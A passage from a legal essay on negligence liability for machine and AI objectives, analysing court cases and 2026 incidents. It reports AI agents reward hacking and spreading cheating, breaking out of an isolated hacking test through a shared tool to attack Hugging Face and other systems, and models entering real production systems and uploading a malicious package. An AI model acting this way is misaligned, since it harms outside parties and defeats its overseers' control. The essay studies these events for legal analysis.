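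In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the same court that heard the Cali case. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, filed briefs supporting Tesla on the same day. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending after the filings.

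The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If courts accepted that argument for AI, a developer could leave a limit out of an objective as long as its competitors did too. But following industry practice has long not been a complete defense to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had them. Industry practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and the Chamber's point is stronger when a feature is new and unproven.

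The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The $200 million punitive award is about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the victims' losses, so it would fall to about $128 million if only that share counts as compensation. If the victims' total losses count, the award is only about 1.6 times the compensation and would not change.

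The verdict matters most to developers because the driver's serious carelessness did not excuse the company. Jurors could blame McGee for looking away and still blame Tesla for a system that could be used on the wrong kind of road. A comparable AI agent would be one that accepts tasks its developer knows it can't perform safely. However, the jury was assessing a product and its warnings, so it did not have to find that any particular engineer had been careless. In 2023, two California juries had cleared Tesla in other Autopilot trials. Even if the Eleventh Circuit upholds the verdict, its reading of Florida product liability law won't bind Florida's state courts.

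### A trade at 250 times the market price

The closest judicial examination of an instruction to a machine came in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a trading dispute decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. Every program ran as written, but the result was absurd.

Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies. It also placed about 98 percent of the market-making orders there, meaning the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. The trouble developed in four steps:

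1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program stopped placing new ones, and the list of offers gradually emptied.
2. By 19 April so few offers were left that the exchange's software misjudged the finances of two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency. It treated them as unable to repay.
3. The software automatically placed orders for them to buy ether at the best available price, with no upper limit.
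4. A trading firm called B2C2 was by then offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, because its program used that price when it had too little market data. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The programs made 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible.

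Quoine replied that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 was taking advantage of it. Nobody at B2C2 had known that the trades were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges held that the court should look at what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to exploit the mistake.

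The programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, explained that the program would stop running without a price to work with. He had started with "a very high number", reduced it to 50 bitcoin, and settled on 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program working and protect his firm if something unexpected happened. Boonen had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price and had not considered in detail how such a trade might happen. The majority saw nothing improper in this, so B2C2 won its contract claim.

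Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was going on would have thought. Any such trader would have seen a serious error, and Boonen evidently did, because his email to Quoine the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever happens.

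The majority's test protects people who can explain why they wrote an instruction. It works for B2C2's program because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges limited their reasoning to such programs. If an AI agent chooses its own way to do a task, there may be no line of code for its author to explain. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop for computers that might have "a mind of their own", which in effect left the question open. Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not depend on what anyone knew when they wrote the prompt. If a booking agent was about to cancel a stranger's reservation, a court could ask whether a reasonable person who saw this would have thought that something had gone wrong.

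Quoine's own software had the least complete instructions in the case, because it bought at the best available price without any ceiling. The court held Quoine liable for cancelling the resulting trades. A risk statement on Quoine's website said that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but Quoine had not given users enough notice to make that statement part of the contract. An AI company that puts a sensible limit in a policy document but not in its contracts could have the same problem.

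Because this was a contract case, the judges did not have to decide whether Quoine or Boonen had been negligent. The case is still good evidence that courts can assess specifications. The judges traced a single number through successive versions of a program and reached a reasoned view about why it was there. They had the programmer's testimony to help them, and they could understand what the number meant by reading it, which people cannot do with the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

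### A chatbot's refund advice

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the only one of the six cases in which a tribunal ordered a company to pay for negligence over information its software gave a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

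In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless statements that someone reasonably relies on. Rivers held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The airline had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and it had not done so. It also did not explain why a customer should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

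Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers could not consider what it had been instructed to do, how it had been tested or how often it made mistakes. He inferred that the company had been careless from the chatbot's wrong answer and the lack of any good explanation for it. Ramakrishnan's proposal would similarly let juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour. Rivers's inference helped Moffatt, who had no lawyer and could hardly have investigated a chatbot over a few hundred dollars. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could still have presented evidence of that testing.

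The decision carries little authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose rulings don't bind courts. Steve Hedley, a legal academic, wrote a few days later that it was "a low-level decision" and that its analysis was rather superficial (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). He also expected it to be the first of many similar cases. The tribunal's reasoning depends on the customer having relied on what the company said. The stranger on the gym waitlist had not relied on anything, so a claim for the stranger's loss would meet the usual restrictions on claims for financial harm.

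### Fraud by default in Michigan

Of the six sets of instructions, those of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did the most harm. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, a system meant to detect people claiming benefits dishonestly. Over about two years it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. Employers reported earnings for a whole quarter, and the system could spread these evenly over the weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and then claimed benefits. Averaging makes it look as if the worker earned about $460 every week, including the seven weeks without work.

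When the system found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Fraud means deliberate deception, which the system could not reliably detect. Its designers used mismatched figures and missed deadlines as proxies for it, and they did not require a person to look at the file before the agency accused someone. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and reversed 93 percent.

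This is an easy case under the Hand formula because the burden of checking was trivial compared with the harm. If the reviewed cases were typical and 93 percent of all findings were wrong, the chance that three chosen at random were all correct is 0.07³, or about 1 in 2,900. A clerk who spent an afternoon checking three files would almost certainly have discovered the problem.

But Michigan law protects state agencies from most negligence claims over their official work, so the claimants in the main cases relied instead on due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed due process claims against agency officials to go ahead. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for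 violations of their rights under its constitution. The state agreed to settle for $20 million a few months later.

Due process suited these claims well because the claimants had to prove only that the state had punished them without a fair procedure, not that anybody had written the rules carelessly. The rulings are therefore relevant to other governments that automate decisions about benefits or taxes. They would not help customers sue a private company that wrongly flagged them as fraudsters, because private companies generally don't owe their customers due process.

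### A car accused of driving carelessly

In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, the claimant tried to avoid the question of what instructions the machine had been given. In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco behind a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt that General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was testing. According to his complaint, the car started to change lanes and he moved forward, but it then swerved back and knocked him to the ground.

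Cruise gave a different account in its report to California's motor vehicle department. It said the car had abandoned the lane change because the gap was closing, and that Nilsson, who had been riding between two lanes, had moved into its path. Police also blamed him in a report for overtaking when it was unsafe.

If Nilsson's version is correct, the software had a rule for abandoning a lane change but did not adequately account for someone who had moved into the space behind the car. Nilsson did not allege this in his complaint. His only claim was for negligence, and he alleged that the car itself had driven negligently, as a human driver might. Under this theory, General Motors would pay because it was responsible for the car.

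That approach, which resembles Abbott's, appeals to claimants because jurors know how a careful driver changes lanes. But a car isn't a legal person and can't owe a duty of care, so a court would have needed some further reason to hold the company liable for the car's driving. No court ruled on the question. Nilsson sued in January 2018, and the parties settled within about five months for an undisclosed amount.

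Lawyers often cite *Nilsson* as the first lawsuit of its kind, but it has no value as a precedent because General Motors paid to settle it. Companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so the settlement isn't strong evidence that the argument would have succeeded.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the machine was told | What was missing | Legal basis | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
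| Flight 965 | Fly to "R" | Which beacon R meant | Treaty, negligence and product defect | Appeal ruling on the treaty; jury split of fault |
| *Benavides* | Keep to the lane and speed | A limit on where drivers could use it | Design defect and failure to warn | Jury verdict, under appeal |
| *Quoine* | Buy at the best available price | A maximum price | Contract | Final appeal ruling |
| *Moffatt* | Unknown | Consistency with the airline's actual policy | Negligent misrepresentation | Small-claims decision |
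| MiDAS | Treat mismatches and silence as fraud | Proof of intent and a human check | Constitutional rights | Appeal rulings, then settlement |
| *Nilsson* | Not public | Allegedly, enough care for a passing rider | Negligence | Settlement with no ruling |

None of the six cases produced a binding ruling on whether someone was negligent in writing an objective. The appeal courts decided questions about a treaty, a contract and constitutional rights. The findings of negligence came from a trial judge in the Cali litigation and a small-claims tribunal in Canada, and other courts do not have to follow either decision. The trial judge also focused mainly on what the pilots did after they entered the instruction.

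These few cases don't support the view that courts can't judge incomplete instructions to machines. Judges and juries dealt sensibly with a beacon's name, a fallback price and a road on which Autopilot should not have been running. In each case, though, someone could state the missing limit in a sentence that a person with no technical training could understand. That is usually possible for a system prompt but often not for a training reward. The cases don't show how a jury would handle a training reward, so the sceptics' doubts carry more weight there.

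The cases also suggest that it is easier to prove an instruction lacked a necessary limit when that limit had already been recorded elsewhere. Boeing had a software update that kept waypoints on the screen, Air Canada had the correct policy on another page, and Quoine had a statement about abnormal prices. Each was evidence of what the instruction should have included. A developer's published model specification could serve the same purpose.

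Settlements are one reason there are so few rulings. Most of the Cali families settled with American, Michigan settled with its benefit claimants, and General Motors settled with Nilsson. The chatbot case *Garcia* and many of the social media cases also settled. *Benavides* is an exception because Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla then lost a verdict four times as large, with dozens of similar cases pending.

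A company in that position has more to lose from a bad precedent than any one claimant has to gain by winning, so it can afford to offer more than a single case is worth. An injured person who needs the money has little reason to refuse. Settlement terms are often confidential, so the instructions, test results and internal warnings that would help the next court may never become public.

Settlement probably distorts the record as well as shrinking it. When an omission is obviously careless, both sides can predict the result, so the defendant has good reason to settle before a judge rules. The disputes that reach a decision tend to be those where the parties disagree strongly about their chances, or where too little is at stake for anyone to hire a lawyer. In Moffatt's case against Air Canada, for example, an employee represented the airline and Moffatt appeared without a lawyer. A developer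 reading the decided cases could easily conclude that courts rarely blame anyone for a careless objective, because many of the clearest examples may have been settled privately.

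## Whether the harm was foreseeable

In each of those six disputes, the missing limit was easy to state once someone had noticed it. Defendants in AI cases will often argue that nobody could have noticed the missing limit in time, because the system reached the harm by a route no person would have thought of. Claimants will reply that the route doesn't matter because everyone in the field knew that such systems cause this kind of harm, and both statements will often be true.

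Foreseeability matters at two points in almost every negligence claim. When jurors decide breach, the foreseeable probability and severity of the harm are the P and L of the Hand formula. Foreseeability then limits the scope of liability. In most American states, judges also consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty. Whether the harm counts as foreseeable at each point depends heavily on how generally it is described.

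### Oil, paraffin and molten cyanide

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing another ship, molten metal set it alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, though they could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard Australian appeals, held that the operators did not have to pay for the fire because fire was a different kind of damage from fouling.

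*Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963) reached the opposite result. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a break. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy suffered severe burns. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though nobody could have expected it to happen through an explosion.

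Both outcomes depended heavily on how the judges described the harm. The boy would have lost if the judges had called his injury "harm from an explosion", and the wharf's owner would have won if they had called its loss "damage from spilled oil". Later courts have not always chosen their descriptions consistently. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten cyanide, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt over a worker. The English Court of Appeal rejected his claim because a splash was foreseeable but an eruption wasn't, which is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*.

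In a second case over the harbour fire, the owners of two damaged ships presented better evidence, which showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known a fire was possible, although very unlikely. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), the Privy Council held the operators liable because they could have stopped the spill at no expense, and a small risk is enough for liability when the precaution costs so little.

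In the first case, the wharf's owner could not easily argue that anyone could foresee a fire, because the operators would have asked why its own welders carried on working above the oil. A business that deploys an AI agent and later sues the developer could face the same problem. Evidence that everyone knew agents behave this way would also make the business look careless for having used one without limits.

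American courts have a more disciplined way to choose how to describe the harm. Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, which the American Law Institute published in 2010, limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, not because it was heavy, so he isn't liable for the toe. A court therefore has to say first why the conduct was careless, and that reason largely determines how to describe the harm.

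### Describing what an agent did

Suppose a court finds that the supplier of the gym-booking agent was careless because it never told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone. This was careless because it created a risk that the agent would interfere with a stranger's booking. Under section 29, it makes no difference whether the agent did so through a flaw in the cancellation system or by guessing a password. If the agent had instead crashed the gym's computer and jammed an electronic door, trapping someone inside, the supplier could argue much more strongly that this harm was outside that risk.

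A little arithmetic shows why "nobody could have predicted this" is often true but beside the point. Suppose an agent could harm strangers in 1,000 different ways, each independent of the others and each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Any particular one is remote. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − (999/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

The supplier could not have predicted which of the 1,000 possible harms would occur, but it should have expected some harm like the one that did. It also didn't need to predict the specific harm, because a general limit on touching other people's property, enforced by software controls, would guard against many of them at once.

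It is also a mistake to describe the harm too broadly. If the risk is that "an AI system might do something its maker didn't want", every accident is foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement has no purpose. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* raises the question of whether anyone could sue over the existential danger that AI executives describe. The executives' statements might matter in a case about catastrophic risk, but they would hardly help a jury decide whether a developer should have expected trouble with gym bookings. A warning is useful evidence to the extent that a careful person who read it would have known what to do differently.

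### Lior, Abungu and Rane

Some legal scholars think these rules work poorly for AI. Yavar Bathaee has argued that if a model's developers can't foresee what it will do, it is hard to expect a "reasonable person" to. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that a developer who cannot predict how an AI might cause harm cannot know which tests or safeguards would be enough. Three later writers reject the conclusion that developers should therefore escape liability, but they would change different parts of the analysis.

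Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) would leave the law as it is. Lior divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and alignment failures, in which the system pursues something other than the goal people gave it. Foreseeability causes little difficulty for the first two. Alignment failures are foreseeable in general but very hard to foresee in particular, so the result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Lior would have courts describe it broadly when they decide proximate cause, because companies know about the alignment problem and sell the technology anyway. Otherwise, companies could use the problem to avoid liability altogether.

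That argument needs a limit. Lior cites the well-known thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world while making paperclips as a sign that catastrophic harm is foreseeable, but a jury could hardly use it to decide which precautions a particular company should have taken. Section 29 provides a limit by requiring the claimant to identify the careless choice before describing the risk.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that the most urgent problem is duty, which a judge decides as a question of law. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a passenger's package of fireworks exploded at a station and a woman some distance away was hurt. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty because harm to her was not foreseeable. Courts in Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states have since stopped considering foreseeability when deciding duty. Most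 state courts still consider it, and many ask whether the claimant's particular injury was foreseeable. A judge who does this in an AI case could dismiss it before a jury hears any evidence about what the developer knew.

Abungu proposes that those courts treat injuries caused by autonomous agents' misalignment, malfunction or misuse as a foreseeable category of harm. Juries would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause, which would limit liability. The proposal covers claims against developers for personal injury, so it would help a patient whose surgery a scheduling agent wrongly postponed, but not the person on the gym waitlist.

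The justification is that developers chose the unpredictability. On Abungu's account, opacity and autonomy result from "abstraction choices", design decisions that favour accuracy and efficiency over a system people can explain. A developer could have used a simple decision tree or a set of written rules. One objection is that every leading company uses the same opaque methods, so using them looks more like following the state of the art than making a choice. Another is that companies spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, though Abungu replies that developers treat this research as secondary to performance.

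The claim about choice is true but supports a weaker conclusion than Abungu draws. Nobody could build a useful coding agent out of a decision tree, so for most agents the real alternative was not to build them, and negligence courts rarely count that as a precaution. A more modest version of the argument works better. Someone who chooses to build a system that finds its own methods has reason to expect surprises, and so can't use surprise as an excuse.

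In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane focuses more on who could have foreseen the harm than on how specifically it is described. People predict one another well because they share biology and experience, but those instincts mislead them about AI, which can sound human while behaving quite differently. Rane therefore argues that ordinary users shouldn't have to foresee an AI's mistakes. Its creators could foresee many of them with enough testing, but they currently have the least incentive to look for them.

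Rane would have courts judge each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew, or could have learned, about the system. Courts would start by presuming that AI is less predictable than a person. A developer could rebut that presumption by publishing a full analysis of the model's behaviour, or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of real uses. This approach deals with breach more directly than Lior's or Abungu's. A court using it could reach different conclusions about Andrew and the company that trained his agent over the same cancelled reservation, which seems right.

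### What developers knew by the summer of 2026

Courts must judge foreseeability as of the time of the conduct. In *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954), anaesthetic contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers had paralysed two patients in 1947. Doctors did not learn of this danger until 1951, so the hospital was not negligent. Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that stored its anaesthetic the same way in 1954 would not have had this defence.

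Knowledge about specification gaming accumulated in much the same way, though more publicly. In 2016, OpenAI reported that its boat-racing agent went in circles instead of finishing the race. In June 2025, the evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to cheat in about 30 percent of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 percent of runs on a broader set of tasks. METR thought the difference might arise because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. So a developer could already know that models cheated and something about the conditions that encouraged it.

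OpenAI has since described reward hacking as a "long-standing problem" that is present in all current frontier language models. It says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that some slip through as training tasks become more complex. A company that has written this can't easily argue that it didn't expect reward hacking in general, though it can still argue that it had no reason to expect a hack that reached outside its own computers.

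Later evidence suggests that agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, published on 23 November 2026, Sumer Vaid reported 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Anyone who deploys a team of agents in 2027 should expect one agent's shortcut to spread to others. The study can't show what anyone should have known in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI were already copying one another.

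### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. Each task asked an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, inside isolated virtual computers without internet access. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' abilities.

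Some of the agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They left messages for one another in a shared software tool, used it to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform they guessed might host solutions. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message system. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had misunderstood how OpenAI's version of the test was scored, and the extra work gained them nothing.

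The intrusion followed two months of warning signs, which OpenAI set out in its technical report.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving each other notes during training, and by 26 May had used a flaw in the shared tool to reach the internet | One team saw message activity and forbidden internet access late in the month |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of the tool during a hacking test, and eventually overloaded it | On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
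| 5 to 7 July | Lost their access when staff took the tool offline | Staff found the takeover, blocked the known routes and resumed hacking tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Rebuilt the message system, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led staff to investigate, connect the agents to Hugging Face and disclose the incident |

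The written task was probably clear enough. One agent reasoned that its instructions covered the test target and "not external HF", then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. The omission was in the training reward, which measured whether an agent got the answer but not always how. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards for answers they got by cheating. One agent, for example, copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. Cheating became more common as training went on. OpenAI has since expanded its use of graders that check the method and reward an agent for stopping when a task is broken.

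### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI has a serious argument that the intrusion was unforeseeable. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". The technical report describes an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents happened to combine. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. In its August report, OpenAI called the intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. That claim looks weaker now, because *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) lists a May attack on RubyGems, a software service, among the hacks that came to light later.

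Before Hugging Face knew who was behind the same attack, it described the attack as matching a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to KQED. OpenAI was referring to a coordinated attack through several unknown flaws, while Hugging Face meant the broader, familiar idea that capable agents might break into systems on their own.

The parts of OpenAI's unusual combination were also less surprising than the whole. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message system. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

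(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI calculated the 93 percent figure only after the incident. But it could have counted the tasks that no model had solved beforehand, and METR's work had shown that the conditions of a test can strongly affect how often models cheat.

The date of the alleged carelessness matters more than the choice of description. If a claimant said OpenAI was careless in setting up the test environment before May, the company could point to its precautions and to the unknown flaws. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is much harder to defend. By then staff knew that agents had taken over the tool meant to keep them off the internet. Staff blocked the routes they knew of, but the agents found others within days. Section 29 would be little obstacle to the claimant here, because the risk in resuming was that agents would get out again and enter other people's systems.

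OpenAI also omitted an easy precaution. It already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but had not applied them to this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitoring the models without intervening would not have stopped them from showing what they could do, so the purpose of the test was not a good reason to leave it out. Even a small risk of escape would have justified monitoring under the reasoning in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*.

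OpenAI responds that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message system or understand its significance. That would matter a good deal if a claimant had to prove recklessness. It helps less against a negligence claim, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's blog post on the same day says they "should have", and a claimant's lawyer would quote that wording to a jury.

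### The lawsuit over the intrusion

Hugging Face has not sued, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed a case against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to a CNBC report cited by Constantin, it appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

LASST's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute. It was brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices. The statute requires "knowing" access, so LASST must show more than that OpenAI should have foreseen the intrusion, as it might argue in a negligence case. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges employees or officers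 caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The complaint also cites a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence, most of which comes from OpenAI's technical report and the independent investigation. LASST relies on the missing safeguards, the events of May and June, and the decision to resume tests on 7 July. It says about 700 agents took part in the attack, and some of them reasoned that their actions were "out of scope and unethical" but did not try to notify a human.

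These facts would make a respectable negligence case, but they are weaker proof of knowledge. Staff knew that agents had broken out of their restrictions before, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there knew, between 8 and 13 July, that agents were inside another company's systems. Wilful blindness generally requires someone to strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. Advising that a test need not stop looks more like poor judgement than deliberate avoidance. Internal messages could change that assessment if the case gets far enough for LASST to obtain them.

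LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. This argument is plausible because California's supreme court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can sue when it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its mission. OpenAI may reply that briefing people on AI incidents is part of such a group's normal work.

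The group is asking for an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and is not seeking damages. In deciding whether to grant such an order, the court would have to consider what is likely to happen next. The complaint lists other incidents that came to light after July, including the RubyGems attack and attacks on Australian government websites. An OpenAI spokesperson called what happened at Hugging Face "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". Bot Mutiny's report of 3 October, four days after the filing, mentions no ruling.

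### Models that believed nothing was real

Anthropic's incidents involved a simpler mistake. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had been told they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Cohen and colleagues wrote in early August that the models had entered the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by 9 September. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

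Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The finding of recklessness is about the models and doesn't establish whether the company took care.

A foreseeability defence would be harder to make here than in OpenAI's case. The agents at OpenAI had to discover unknown flaws to get out, whereas a misconfigured connection is among the most common faults in computing. The instruction also made the fault more dangerous. A demolition foreman who tells the crew that a building is empty has to be sure of it, because the crew will stop looking for people. Similarly, an agent told that its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back, so whoever writes that instruction should check that it is true. Checking a test environment's network connection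 is a small burden compared with the harm a hacking agent could do.

The models' failure to notice the evidence would not necessarily help the company either. If the limit is meant to protect outsiders when a model misjudges its situation, then the risk of such a misjudgment is what makes it careless to leave the limit out.

### Publishing a risk

LASST built much of its case from a report that OpenAI chose to publish. American rules of evidence generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it. They also generally exclude evidence of repairs made after the harm, but many courts don't apply that exclusion to the investigation that led to the repair. For these reasons, a lawyer might reasonably advise another developer to put less in writing.

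How strong this incentive is depends on what courts do with ignorance. Suppose the invented booking company could pay $10,000 to look for a particular failure. There is a 20 percent chance that the failure exists, in which case it will cause $300,000 of harm unless the company spends $40,000 to fix it. Looking, and fixing whatever turns up, costs an average of

$10,000 + 0.2 × $40,000 = $18,000

If the company doesn't look, the expected harm is $60,000, but the company pays only if a court decides that it should have looked. Looking saves the company money if the chance of that ruling is above 30 percent. A court that takes "should have known" seriously can therefore remove much of the financial incentive not to look, at least when there is a fix to find.

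The company has less reason to investigate when no fix is known. It would spend $10,000 to learn of a danger it couldn't remove, and if it kept running the agent, there would be a record that it knew. A developer studying its training reward is closer to this position, and Rane's paradox is real in this case. Society still benefits from the research, because the developer could restrict the agent's access or warn other people.

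Publication also raises the standard of care for every company running similar tests. Once OpenAI has described agents passing messages through a shared tool, its competitors should watch for the same behaviour. This favours disclosure overall, though not for the company that discloses, which bears the legal exposure from its own report.

OpenAI published anyway, but this is only weak evidence that the worry is exaggerated, because OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Warning signs inside a company, like the messages that agents left for one another in May, are a better test of the worry. The public might never have heard about those messages without the July intrusion.

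Federal aviation law offers a partial solution. It bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but lets them prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of what went wrong while leaving its logs, instructions and test results available to the court. Rane would instead reward disclosure by letting developers use published testing to rebut the presumption against them. The aviation model would do more to encourage candour after an accident, but claimants could not use the developer's analysis. Without OpenAI's explanation of its own logs, a small nonprofit or a single injured customer might not have known what they showed.

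## Which author of the objective should pay

Several people may have been able to foresee the same harm. When an AI agent injures a stranger, the developer may have written a training reward that favoured finishing tasks, the deployer may have left a limit out of the system prompt, and the user may have made a request that needed that limit. Courts have long divided losses among careless parties, as the jury did after the Cali crash. They first decide whose conduct caused the harm, then how much each party should pay.

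### Several missing precautions

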